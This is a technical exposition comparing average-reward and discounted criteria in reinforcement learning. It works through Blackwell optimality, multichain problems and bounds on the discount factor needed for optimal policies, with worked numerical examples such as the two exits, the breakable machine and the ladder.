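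Their example can be restated with the two towns. Staying in the first town brings 2 a year on average, and moving there from the second brings 3 in the year of the move. Staying in the second town brings 2 + θ, where θ is a small unknown number, and moving there from the first brings 0. Living in the second town has the higher average if θ is positive, and living in the first does if θ is negative. If θ is 0, the averages tie, but living in the first town has the higher bias because moving there brings 1 more than the average and moving away brings 2 less.

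When θ = 0, a learner that simply solves the problem with its current estimates will wrongly recommend the second town about half the time, however much data it has, because its estimate of θ will be slightly positive that often. The algorithm that Boone and Tuynman propose avoids this by treating differences smaller than t to the power −1/4 as ties after t steps. This tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. It shrinks more slowly than the errors in the estimates, so a true tie eventually stays within it, while a real difference of 0.05 exceeds it after about 160,000 steps. Boone and Tuynman prove that for every rung of the ladder the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero.

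Knowing when to stop is harder. Suppose the learner must eventually stop and guarantee that its recommendation is wrong with at most some chosen probability, such as 5 per cent. When θ = 0 it can never do this, because no finite amount of data rules out a tiny positive or negative θ. This is true even if the only goal is the highest average reward, although both towns offer that at θ = 0 and either recommendation would be right.

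Boone and Tuynman show that the learner can stop if and only if the problem has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if the agent can't do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy, judged first by average reward and then, if that ties, by the immediate reward plus the bias of the next state. At θ = 0 the policy of settling in the second town passes this test, although its bias is lower. An agent in the first town gains nothing by delaying the move for a year, because it gets 2 that year, which is just the average, and must still make the costly move afterwards. It would save something only by never moving, and the test covers only one-time changes. So there are two Bellman-optimal policies, and the learner can't stop.

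The condition is the same for every rung, so aiming only for the best average is no easier than aiming for Blackwell optimality. A tie in average reward does not always prevent a learner from identifying a correct policy and stopping. Suppose staying in the second town brings a reward of only 1, and two roads lead from there to the first town, one with a reward of 3 and the other with 0. Both roads give the same average reward, but only the policy that takes the road with reward 3 is Bellman-optimal. By the theorem, a learner can identify this policy and stop, and the policy is the right answer at every rung.

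### A defect, or the right kind of indifference

Dewanto and Gallagher call average reward "underselective" in such problems and believe that one always wants the most selective criterion available. Boone and Tuynman call it "often too asymptotic". The practical case for this view is strong, since no real agent runs forever. If the agent in the corridor takes one step a second, it wastes about its first 12 days, which may be tolerable for a machine that will run for years. If it takes one step a day, it wastes more than 2,700 years. The average reward is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how long the agent runs.

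On the other reading, the ties are correct. If the task never ends, any finite loss becomes a negligible share of the total, and a criterion meant to measure the long-run rate of reward should give two policies with the same rate the same score. A tie also doesn't favor the more wasteful policy. A designer who cares about the start can use the bias as a second criterion to choose between tied policies, which never lowers the average reward.

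Breaking the tie takes a further judgement, however, and choosing a discount factor makes that judgement implicitly. In the example with 10 and 5, agents with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 break the same tie in opposite ways, and the average reward gives no basis for choosing between them. The bias breaks the tie by counting a reward the same whenever it comes, which is a natural choice for someone with no reason to discount. The third rung is harder to defend on those grounds, because it ranks 2 now above 1 now and 1 later only because the reward comes sooner. Someone who doesn't care about timing could reasonably leave that tie alone.

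## Choices that cannot be undone

In a unichain problem, nothing the agent does in transient states affects its average reward. When the agent can end up in more than one set of states, an early choice can determine which one, and the resulting difference in reward is permanent. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* gives the example of an agent that descends a steep slope and can't climb back. If rewards are 0.01 lower per step at the bottom, that one decision lowers the agent's average reward by 0.01.

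A choice can permanently lower the agent's average reward only if it leads somewhere worse and there is no way back. An agent in the corridor of a million rooms can never go back, but its choices there don't have this effect because it reaches the same car problem whatever it does. Some multichain problems also contain no such choice. In the problem with two towns, for example, an agent in the worse town can always move to the other.

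In such problems a policy's average reward is a list of numbers, one per starting state. Suppose the army averages a reward of 3 a year and the navy 2. The policy of choosing the army then averages 3 from the undecided state, 3 from the army and 2 from the navy. If an undecided school leaver tosses a coin instead, the average from the undecided state is 2.5, the probability-weighted mean of the two outcomes, although each career averages either 3 or 2.

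### Two exits

Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, describes a problem with a single decision. The agent starts in a state with two exits and can never return to it. The steady exit gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The bonus exit gives slightly less per step but adds a one-off bonus on the first step. Boone leaves both amounts as variables. If the bonus exit gives 0.99 per step and the one-off bonus is 10, the rewards are 10.99, 0.99, 0.99 and so on.

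| γ | Steady exit: 1/(1 − γ) | Bonus exit: 0.99/(1 − γ) + 10 | Higher discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 19.9 | Bonus |
| 0.99 | 100 | 109 | Bonus |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,910 | Steady |

For the general rule, write d for the loss per step and b for the one-off gain. The steady exit has the higher discounted value when

d/(1 − γ) > b, which is the same as γ > 1 − d/b.

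Here d/b is 0.01/10, so the switch comes at a discount factor of 0.999. If the loss per step were 0.001, it would come at 0.9999. The formula is exact here because the rewards never vary after the first step and the remainder is zero. In the two-choice problem, the same calculation gave only an approximate answer. Boone uses this problem with constant rewards after the first step to show that a general bound on the required discount factor can't be improved.

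Without discounting, the two exits have yielded the same total reward after 1,000 steps. After a million steps, an agent that took the bonus exit is 9,990 behind, and the gap keeps growing. In the two-choice problem, a designer who noticed that γ = 0.8 was too low could raise it, and the agent would go right from the next round on. Raising γ after the agent has taken the bonus exit doesn't help, because the average reward from there is 0.99 under every policy.

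Suppose we add a one-way road from the bonus side to the steady side, and taking it uses one step with the usual reward of 0.99. An agent with any γ above 0 then collects the 10, takes the road and averages 1, so choosing the bonus first no longer lowers its long-run average. This changes if taking the road also carries a large enough penalty. After the move, the agent receives 0.01 more at every step, and the discounted value of that gain is 0.01γ/(1 − γ), or 0.99 at γ = 0.99. An agent with that discount factor won't accept a penalty of 2, although the extra reward would make up for it in 200 steps. It stays on the worse side forever, as it would if there were no road.

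### A machine that can break for good

The agent at the two exits faces a certain loss, but often a permanent loss is only a risk. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a machine can run fast or slowly. Running fast gives a reward of 1 per step, but after each step the machine breaks down with probability p, and the reward is 0 from then on. Running slowly gives 0.9 per step with no risk of breakdown.

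Write F for the discounted value of always running fast. The machine earns 1 now and is still working at the next step with probability 1 − p, so F = 1 + γ(1 − p)F, which gives

F = 1/(1 − γ + γp)

Always running slowly is worth 0.9/(1 − γ). Running fast is therefore better when

1 − γ > 0.9(1 − γ + γp)

0.1(1 − γ) > 0.9γp

p < (1 − γ)/(9γ)

At γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01/8.91, about 0.0011, or one breakdown in 891 steps. At γ = 0.999 it is one in 8,991.

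The slow machine is better by average reward for any p above 0. A machine that always runs fast is certain to break down eventually, so it averages 0, while the slow machine averages 0.9. If p is exactly 0, the fast machine averages 1, so it is better. The choice therefore depends on whether p is zero or just very small, which no finite test of the machine could establish.

An agent with γ = 0.99 accepts a risk of p = 0.001, but the discounted values are nearly equal, at 91 for fast and 90 for slow. In expected total reward, the slow machine overtakes the fast one after about 215 steps. After 10,000 steps, the slow machine has earned 9,000, while the fast one is almost certainly broken and has an expected total of about 1,000. Running slowly is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs the machine for 10,000 steps, and it is also the policy with the higher average reward.

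With p at one in a trillion and one step a second, the fast machine stays ahead in expected total reward for about 6,800 years. An agent that maximises average reward still runs the machine slowly and gives up a tenth of its income throughout. The objection is stronger if the slow machine's owner is offered a one-off reward of 1,000,000 for a single action that has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the machine. Accepting lowers the average from 0.9 by less than a billionth, and at the same rate the expected loss would take about 35 million years to add up to the million. The agent would still refuse, because maximising average reward means giving up any finite amount to avoid any chance of a permanent loss, however small.

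What makes average reward so strict is the assumption that the breakdown lasts for ever. Suppose instead that a repair takes n steps, during which the machine earns nothing. A machine that always runs fast then works for 1/p steps on average before each repair, so its average reward is

(1/p)/(1/p + n) = 1/(1 + np)

This exceeds 0.9 when p is below 1/(9n). An agent that maximises average reward now accepts small risks, and the limit has the same form as the discounted one, with n in place of γ/(1 − γ). Since that ratio is 99 at γ = 0.99, a discounted agent with this γ accepts the same risks as an average-reward agent whose breakdowns are repaired in 99 steps, even if its own breakdowns are never repaired.

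Which choice is sensible depends on how long a breakdown really lasts and how long the owner needs the machine, and neither criterion determines these facts. If there is a 1 per cent chance at every step that the task ends for some unrelated reason, γ = 0.99 describes a real feature of the task, and accepting a risk of one in 1,000 is right. The breakdown can't be built into γ in the same way, because the machine breaks only if the agent runs it fast, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a single discount factor can misrepresent endings that depend on the agent's actions. If the designer picked 0.99 because the algorithm learned well with it, nothing justifies one in 891 as the acceptable risk. The average-reward choice doesn't depend on such a setting, but it relies on the assumption that both the task and the damage last for ever.

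### A goal that the agent never goes to

A discounted agent can also keep incurring a cost forever because escaping it requires larger costs along the way. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in state 0, and the goal is state 5. At each step it moves one state up or down, except that moving down from state 0 leaves it where it is. A move from state x costs x + 1. At the goal, the agent can stop and incur no further costs.

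Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Never setting out costs 1 per step for ever, which is infinite in total. Discounting makes the endless cost finite, namely 1/(1 − γ). The agent therefore never goes to the goal if

1/(1 − γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and simplifying turns this into 5γ⁴ < 1 + γ + γ² + γ³, which holds for γ between 0 and about 0.916.

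| γ | Staying in state 0 for ever | Going to the goal | Lower discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.56 | Staying |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.43 | Staying |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.11 | Going |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14.60 | Going |

At γ = 0.9, the outcome depends on where the agent starts. From state 1, continuing to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.59, while returning to state 0 and staying there costs 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the agent turns back. From state 2, continuing costs 10.65 and turning back costs 12.9, so the agent continues. The discounted-optimal policy therefore has two closed groups of states. Its average cost is 1 if the agent starts in state 0 or 1, and 0 if it starts in any other state. The best possible average cost is 0 from every state, because the agent can always reach the goal.

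The failure requires costs that rise along the way. If every move cost 1, five moves would cost less than endless moves at any discount factor above 0, and the agent would always go to the goal. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can reach a goal but could also circle forever, there are some costs and some discount factor for which the discounted-optimal agent never arrives. The proof does not show that such cases are common. They grant that a careful choice of discount factor could avoid the failure, but regard discounting in robotics as a dangerous departure from real costs such as time or energy. They prefer to let the task end at the goal, with no discounting, and mention average cost as another option.

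An agent that minimizes average cost may also fail to go to the goal if reaching it restarts the task. Suppose that in state 5 the agent gets a bonus and spends one step returning to state 0. A full round then takes six steps and costs 15 minus the bonus, while staying in state 0 for six steps costs 6. The agent therefore goes to the goal only if the bonus exceeds 9. Georgiev and colleagues give the general version of this condition. With a smaller bonus, staying is the right choice under the stated costs, so a designer who wants the agent to keep going to the goal has to make the bonus large enough.

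### Two optimality equations instead of one

In a communicating problem, one number describes the best average from every state. The same holds in weakly communicating problems, which may also have states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, such as the rooms of the corridor. Every unichain problem is weakly communicating. An algorithm for these problems needs to find a single average g and a number h(s) for each state that satisfy

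g + h(s) = the maximum over actions of r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The numbers h(s) work like the bias, measuring how much better it is to start in one state than in another.

A method that solves for a single average reward g can't satisfy this equation at both exits. On the steady side, the only action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, so g + h = 1 + h and g must be 1. On the bonus side, the same reasoning gives g = 0.99.

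The multichain optimality equations therefore allow a separate average for each state:

g(s) = the maximum over all actions of E[g(s′)]

g(s) + h(s) = the maximum, over the actions that attain the first maximum, of r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such equations as comparing first the averages that actions lead to, and then the rewards and biases of the actions that tie. The steady exit leads to an average of 1 and the bonus exit to 0.99, so only the steady exit passes the first equation. The one-off reward of 10 would count in the second equation, but the bonus exit has already been ruled out. In a communicating problem, every action leads to the same best average, so all actions pass the first equation and only the second can distinguish between them.

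Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call the first task navigation, meaning steering towards the best region that the agent can't leave. The second task is to do well inside that region. Their analysis also explains why always running fast reduces the average reward to zero, even when the breakdown probability p is tiny. While the machine works, the best average it can still achieve is 0.9. One fast step lowers this to 0.9(1 − p) in expectation, a drop of 0.9p. A machine that always runs fast takes 1/p such steps on average before it breaks, so the expected total drop is 0.9 for any p, because a smaller drop per step is offset by proportionally more steps.

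The two equations are awkward to solve because the second covers only the actions that pass the first, and an algorithm that estimates the averages may get that list wrong. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, use a modified pair in which both equations cover all actions. This works because one can add a large multiple M of g(s) to h(s), which makes a better average outweigh any one-off reward. At the two exits, the second equation then compares 1 + M for the steady exit with 10.99 + 0.99M for the other, and the steady exit wins or ties once M is at least 999. Discounting has the same effect because the discounted value of the next state includes its average multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 999 at γ = 0.999, the switching point in the table. A high enough discount factor merges the two equations into one, which is why one can run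 a discounted algorithm without knowing whether a problem is multichain.

Value iteration, a standard method, computes the best total reward for one remaining step, then for two, and so on. Dividing the total by the number of steps gives an estimate of the best average, and Lee and Ryu cite a classical result that this estimate converges in every finite problem. They add that in multichain problems the policy it selects might not converge to one with the best average. In the two-exit example the policy does converge, but value iteration selects the bonus exit until the number of remaining steps, n, reaches 1,000, because the bonus exit's total reward of 0.99n + 10 is higher than the steady exit's n. At n = 500 the estimated average is 1.01, only 1 per cent above the true value, but value iteration still selects the wrong exit.

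A learning agent may also never see the alternatives in a single run, because once it takes one exit it gets no data about the other. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* therefore allows for data from several runs or a simulator. It also assumes that the learner knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The basic algorithm uses this knowledge to find the regions where an agent could stay for ever. It learns the best average reward within each region, then decides for each one whether to stay and receive that average or leave for a better region. The paper presents this algorithm and two extensions as, to its authors' knowledge, the first for general multichain problems that need almost no model of the environment and don't use discounting.

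The basic algorithm finds a policy with the best average reward but can lose reward unnecessarily along the way. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay in a region of three states with an average of 2/3, or leave it through the first state for an average of 1. From the second state, the direct route to the exit brings a reward of −K, while a detour through the third state brings a reward of 2. The basic algorithm may choose the direct route because it is shorter. If K is 1,000, the agent then collects 1,002 less reward than it would have on the detour, although the long-run average is the same. One of the extensions is designed to avoid such losses by finding a policy with nearly optimal bias.

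Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by making small changes to its action probabilities, also need a correction. The usual average-reward formula weights each state by the on-policy distribution, the share of time that the policy spends there in the long run. That share is zero for the state with the two exits, so the formula would give no weight to the only choice in the problem. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, add a term for transient states, which multiplies the expected number of visits by the average that each action leads to. With one visit and averages of 1 and 0.99, the added term is 0.01. This is correct, because an agent that takes the steady exit with probability q averages 0.99 + 0.01q, and the derivative of that with respect to q is 0.01. In a unichain problem, all actions lead to the same average, so the term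 vanishes.

Even with the right formula, small changes to a policy may not be enough, because its average reward can jump. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that this can make gradient methods inefficient. If the agent runs the machine fast with probability q at each step and slowly otherwise, the average is 0.9 at q = 0 but 0 for every q above 0, because the machine eventually breaks. Lee and Ryu avoid such jumps by searching only among policies that give every action a positive probability, as neural network policies usually do, and they guarantee a result close to the best of those. For this machine, all of those policies average 0, so every one of them meets the guarantee, and the search excludes the policy of always running slowly.

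## How close to 1 the discount factor must be

In a finite problem, a discounted algorithm finds a policy with the best average reward if γ is close enough to 1. How close γ has to be depends on the problem and on whether the designer wants only the best average reward or a Blackwell-optimal policy.

### Two thresholds

The average-reward threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest average reward, so the Blackwell threshold is at least as high as the average-reward threshold.

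The average-reward threshold and the Blackwell threshold are both 0.5 in the car problem, but they differ in the problem where the agent takes either 10 at once or 5 with a chance of more. Every policy in that problem has an average reward of −1, so the agent gets the best average with any γ, and the average-reward threshold is 0. The Blackwell threshold is 10/11, because the agent chooses the policy that stays best as γ approaches 1 only when γ is above 10/11.

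Every γ above the threshold gives the right policy, but a γ below it can too. For the loop with rewards of 2, −7 and 6, the average-reward threshold is 2/3, but an agent with γ = 0.4 also runs the loop.

The Blackwell threshold is easy to confuse with the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher call that point the critical discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a γ above it may not be enough, by adding a third action to their choice between 1 at once and the sequence 0, 6, −8. The third action brings 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². This expression peaks at exactly 1 when γ = 3/4. Taking the 1 at once is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but at γ = 3/4 the third action is equally good, and an algorithm might return it. As γ approaches 1 the third action is worth only 8/9, so it isn't Blackwell-optimal.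 The critical discount factor is therefore 1/2 and the Blackwell threshold 3/4. (Grand-Clément and Petrik add that the third action fails to be average-optimal, but every policy in this problem averages 0.)

### Boone's bound

Boone gives an upper bound on the average-reward threshold. It uses the span of a policy's bias, which is the highest bias in any state minus the lowest. Let g\* and h\* be the average reward and bias of a policy that has the best average from every state and, among such policies, the best bias. Then the threshold is at most

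1 − the minimum of (g\*(x) − g(x)) / (span of h\* + span of h)

where the minimum runs over every state x and every deterministic stationary policy whose average g(x) from that state is below the best. Here h is that policy's bias.

The proof needs only the inequality that a policy's discounted value differs from g(x)/(1 − γ) by at most the span of its bias. A policy's expected total reward over T steps is T·g(x), plus the bias of the starting state, minus the expected bias of the state it reaches, so the total differs from T·g(x) by at most the span. The discounted value equals the expected total reward in a task that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Such a task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the same bound holds with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

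Now compare the best policy with a policy that has a lower average from x. The best policy leads by at least

(g\*(x) − g(x))/(1 − γ) − span of h\* − span of h

This is positive once γ exceeds 1 − (difference in averages) / (sum of the spans), so the worse policy can't be discounted-optimal above that value. Taking the minimum over all worse policies gives the theorem.

In the car problem, Keep has an average reward of 2 and biases of 4 and 0, while Replace has an average reward of 3 and biases of 1.5 and −1.5. The bias spans are therefore 4 and 3, and the bound is 1 − 1/(4 + 3), or about 0.857, although the true threshold is 0.5. In the two-choice problem, the spans are 3.2 for going right and 2.6 for going left, so the bound is 1 − 0.2/5.8, or about 0.966, while the true threshold is 0.841. The bound is exact for the two exits but loose in these two problems because it allows for the worst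 combination of biases, which needn't occur at the state where the agent chooses.

To use the bound, a designer would have to know the average and bias of the best policy and then check every worse policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Boone offers a weaker bound for ergodic problems, in which every policy keeps visiting every state:

1 − Δ/(2RD)

Here Δ is the gap between the best average reward and the next-best average that any policy achieves, and R is the highest reward minus the lowest. D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, over all policies and pairs of states. An algorithm can compute both Δ and D in polynomial time. To find Δ, it forces one action in one state, solves for the best average under that restriction, and repeats this for every state and action.

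Suppose gentle driving brings 1.6 instead of 1.5 in a year with a new car. It then averages 16/15, while hard driving still averages 1. Discounted agents switch to gentle driving at γ = 2/3. Boone's theorem gives a threshold of 0.968 and the computable version gives 0.992, since Δ is 1/15 and both R and D are 2. But computing Δ requires solving the average-reward problem first, which already gives the designer the policy that the high discount factor was supposed to find.

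### Problems without chance

A bound is more useful if it depends only on quantities that the designer knows at the start. Suppose a problem has n states and every reward is a whole number between −W and W. (Rewards that are fractions can be multiplied by a common denominator, which doesn't change which policies are optimal.) If nothing in the problem is random, a discount factor of

1 − 1/(8Wn³)

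is enough for the best average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues trace this result to Zwick and Paterson in 1996. It also follows from Boone's theorem:

- A policy without chance ends in a cycle of at most n steps, so its average is a whole number divided by a number no larger than n. Two such fractions that differ at all differ by at least 1/n².
- No reward is more than 2W away from the average. The agent takes at most n steps to enter the cycle and go around it once, and complete rounds of the cycle add nothing to the bias. So the bias lies between −2nW and 2nW, and its span is at most 4nW.
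- Two spans add up to at most 8nW, and 1/n² divided by 8nW is 1/(8Wn³).

With ten states and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, a γ of 0.999875 is therefore always enough. Allamigeon and colleagues prove a sharper bound, which replaces 8Wn³ with about two thirds of Wn³ when there are five or more states. This lowers the sufficient γ in the example to about 0.9985.

Here is how the general bounds compare with the true thresholds:

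| Problem | True average-reward threshold | Boone's bound | 1 − 1/(8Wn³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (n = 2, W = 6) | 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.997 |
| Two-choice (n = 9, W = 2) | 0.841 | 0.966 | 0.99991 |
| Two exits (n = 3, W = 1,099) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999996 |

W is so large for the two exits because their rewards must be multiplied by 100 to become whole numbers. Some limit on the rewards is unavoidable, because shrinking the loss per step at the bonus exit pushes the threshold as close to 1 as desired without adding any states.

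Blackwell optimality is harder to guarantee, even in deterministic problems. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the required 1/(1 − γ) grows no faster than an exponential of √n·log n. They also construct problems in which it grows at least as fast as an exponential of (n log n) to the power 1/3. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n. In these constructions, two policies tie on many rungs of Veinott's ladder, and the terms after the first difference are very large. γ must be extremely close to 1 to shrink those later terms enough that the first difference determines which policy is better.

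### When transitions are random

With random transitions, the bounds also depend on a whole number M such that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for example, M is 10.

The values of two policies cross only where a polynomial with integer coefficients is zero, and such a polynomial can't have a zero just below γ = 1 unless its coefficients are large. The proof is simplest in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0 when γ = 1. If a nonzero polynomial in ρ has integer coefficients of absolute value at most C, dividing out any common factor of ρ leaves a constant term of absolute value at least 1. When 0 < ρ < 1/(2C), the other terms add up to less than C(ρ + ρ² + …) in absolute value, which is less than 1. They can't cancel the constant term, so the polynomial has no positive zero below 1/(2C).

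In 2009 Andersson and Miltersen used this kind of argument to bound the Blackwell threshold for a class of two-player games. In 2023 Grand-Clément and Petrik did the same for any finite decision problem, whatever its closed groups. They compared every pair of policies, which leads to polynomials of degree 2n − 1, and applied a theorem about the distance between any two zeros of a polynomial. That theorem is more general than the problem needs, and the resulting bound is extremely close to 1.

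*Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the bound by finding tighter limits on the coefficients and using theorems that limit only how close zeros can be to 1. Its results cover two-player games in which the players never move at the same time, including decision problems as the one-player case.

In 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues reduced the polynomials themselves. If a policy isn't discounted-optimal, the agent can improve it by changing its action in a single state, so it is enough to compare policies that differ in one state. This lowers the degree to n − 1 and makes the coefficients much smaller. The Blackwell threshold, written as an interest rate, is then at least

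1 / (4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1)

where the last factor is 10 for four states and 70 for seven.

The 2026 paper also corrects a mistake in one of the 2025 methods. That method measures a polynomial by its Mahler measure, which multiplies the size of the leading coefficient by the sizes of all zeros, real or complex, that lie further than 1 from the origin. The method relied on a theorem that Dubickas published in 1995 without a necessary condition, that the logarithm of the Mahler measure must be smaller than the degree. The theorem is false without this condition, as Dubickas acknowledged in a 1998 paper. Allamigeon and colleagues restore the condition and use a cruder inequality for the polynomials it excludes. The repaired method never gives a better bound than the simple argument above when transitions are random, but it still gives the best known bound for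 some deterministic problems. The 2025 bound in the next table comes from a different method, which the mistake doesn't affect.

### A ladder that needs an extreme discount factor

The 2026 bound can't be improved much, because Allamigeon and colleagues have an example that comes close to it. Restated with rewards instead of the paper's costs, the example has an agent at the foot of a ladder with n states, including the foot and the top. The agent can stay at the foot for a reward of 0 or attempt a climb for a reward of −1. Each step of the climb succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure returns the agent to the foot. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

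An agent that keeps trying will eventually reach the top, so its average reward is 1, compared with 0 for an agent that stays at the foot. With M = 10 and four states, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. On average, the agent loses 1,000 in reward during the climb, which takes about 1,110 steps. It earns this back in another 1,000 steps at the top.

An attempt needs n − 1 successes in a row, and the top is worth 1/(1 − γ). At the switching point the foot is worth 0, so a failed attempt loses nothing beyond the payment. Attempting is then worth

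γⁿ⁻¹ / (Mⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ)) − 1

This is zero when 1 − γ = γⁿ⁻¹/Mⁿ⁻¹. With M = 10, the switching point is about 0.999 for four states and 0.999999 for seven. Each additional state adds about one more 9. An agent with γ = 0.99 stays in the bottom state of the four-state ladder forever.

The table compares these thresholds with the bounds for W = 1 and M = 10. It lists 1 − γ because writing out the discount factor γ would take too many digits.

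| | Four states | Seven states |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that is always enough, 2023 bound | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶² |
| Distance that is always enough, 2025 bound | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Distance that is always enough, 2026 bound | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Distance that the ladder needs | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The latest bound is too strict by a factor of at most 40 for four states and at most 280 for seven. The ladder matches the bound's factor of Mⁿ⁻¹ exactly but lacks its binomial coefficient, and Allamigeon and colleagues leave that gap as an open problem.

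In this example the average-reward threshold equals the Blackwell threshold, since one policy averages 1 and the other 0. Someone who wants only the best average therefore needs a discount factor just as close to 1. In problems without chance, by contrast, the average-reward threshold approaches 1 only as fast as 1/n³. Allamigeon and colleagues prove a separate bound for average reward in multichain problems with random transitions, the first of its kind, but it also contains Mⁿ⁻¹.

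A bound of this kind lets one solve an average-reward problem by solving the discounted problem with γ above the bound and keeping the policy. In theory, even the 2023 bound is good enough for this. Linear programming can solve a discounted problem in time that grows with the number of digits in γ, and 85 digits is not many, so Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies. The common iterative methods are less suitable because the number of iterations they may need grows with 1/(1 − γ) itself.

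The bounds are of little use for a model estimated from data. If a learner tries each action in each of ten states 1,000 times and uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, M is 1,000. Even with W = 1, the 2026 bound then requires 1 − γ to be at most about 5 × 10⁻³¹. Most ten-state problems surely have much lower thresholds for γ, but the bound must hold for the worst of them.

### Settling for nearly the best average

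A threshold can be very high because two policies have almost the same average reward. Suppose the reward on the right in the two-choice problem is 1.001 instead of 2. Going right then averages 0.2002 per step, and going left averages 0.2. An agent goes right only if γ is above 0.99975. A designer who doesn't mind losing 0.0002 per step has no reason to use such a high discount factor.

Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that in a weakly communicating problem a discount factor of

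γ = 1 − ε/H

gives a policy whose average is within ε of the best. H is the span of the bias of an optimal policy. (Gaubert and colleagues, who cite the result, call H the diameter of the problem, a term that usually means the longest travel time between two states.) In the modified two-choice problem H is about 1.6, so for a loss of at most 0.01 per step, γ = 0.994 is enough.

The result follows from Boone's inequality. Let V be the value of the discounted-optimal policy. The policy's expected reward in state s is V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. This equals (1 − γ)V(s) plus γ times the expected drop in V from s to s′. These drops average to zero in the long run, so the policy's average reward is the long-run average of (1 − γ)V(s). V(s) is at least the discounted value of the policy with the best average reward, which is at least g\*/(1 − γ) − H by Boone's inequality. In a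 weakly communicating problem, g\* is the same in every state, so the average reward of the discounted-optimal policy is at least g\* − (1 − γ)H. With γ = 1 − ε/H, the loss in average reward is at most ε.

This argument doesn't use the smallest difference between two policies' averages, which made Boone's bound so hard to compute. But H can be large. The argument applies to the ladder because the best average there is 1 from every state, but H is about 2,110 with four states and 2.1 million with seven. Tolerating a small loss doesn't help on the ladder because the agent's average is either 1 or 0.

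The argument fails in multichain problems where the best average depends on the state, because the discounted-optimal policy might start in a state where the best average is high and end up in one where it is low. In the example of the machine that can break for good, always running slowly gives a constant reward of 0.9 while the machine works and 0 once it is broken. Every bias is 0, so H is 0, and the formula would allow any discount factor. But at γ = 0.99 and a breakdown probability of 0.001, the agent runs the machine fast, and its average is 0 instead of 0.9.

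Zurek and Chen showed in 2024 that such problems require a second quantity in addition to H. This is the transient time, B, which bounds the expected time any policy spends in its transient states before it settles in a closed group. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor is high enough if 1 − γ is at most a fixed fraction of ε/(B + H). H alone is not enough for the machine, because it is 0 whether p is 0.001 or 0.00001, but the required γ differs. Running fast breaks the machine after 1/p steps on average, so B is 1,000 when p is 0.001, and the agent switches to running slowly at γ = 0.991. When p is 0.00001, B is 100,000 and the agent switches at γ = 0.99991.

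### Distant rewards and nearby distractions

The threshold can be high even when the difference between averages is large, if the best reward is far away and a small one is close by. Denis (2019) studies such sparse-reward problems in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest case, the agent can stay where it is for a small reward r at every step, or walk D steps without reward to a state that pays 1 at every step. Staying is worth r/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴰ/(1 − γ), so the agent walks only if γᴰ is greater than r.

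With r = 0.01, walking raises the average reward a hundredfold. The agent still walks only if γ exceeds 0.955 at a distance of 100 steps, 0.9954 at 1,000 and 0.99954 at 10,000. With γ = 0.99, it walks if the distance is at most 458 steps and otherwise stays.

A designer who knows r, D and the size of the large reward can calculate the threshold. Denis proves that knowing any two of them isn't enough, because for every γ there is a value of the third for which the agent stays with the small reward. In practice the distance D is probably the hardest to know, since the agent may have to reach the large reward to find out how far away it is. Trying discount factors at random doesn't solve this, because the range of suitable values shrinks towards nothing as D grows.

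An algorithm that finds only approximate values may choose a policy with a low average reward even when γ is above the threshold. With r = 0.01, D = 100 and γ = 0.956, just above the threshold, walking has a discounted value of 0.253 and staying has 0.227. A learner that accepts any policy within 0.05 of the best discounted value may therefore return staying, which earns 1 per cent of the best average reward.

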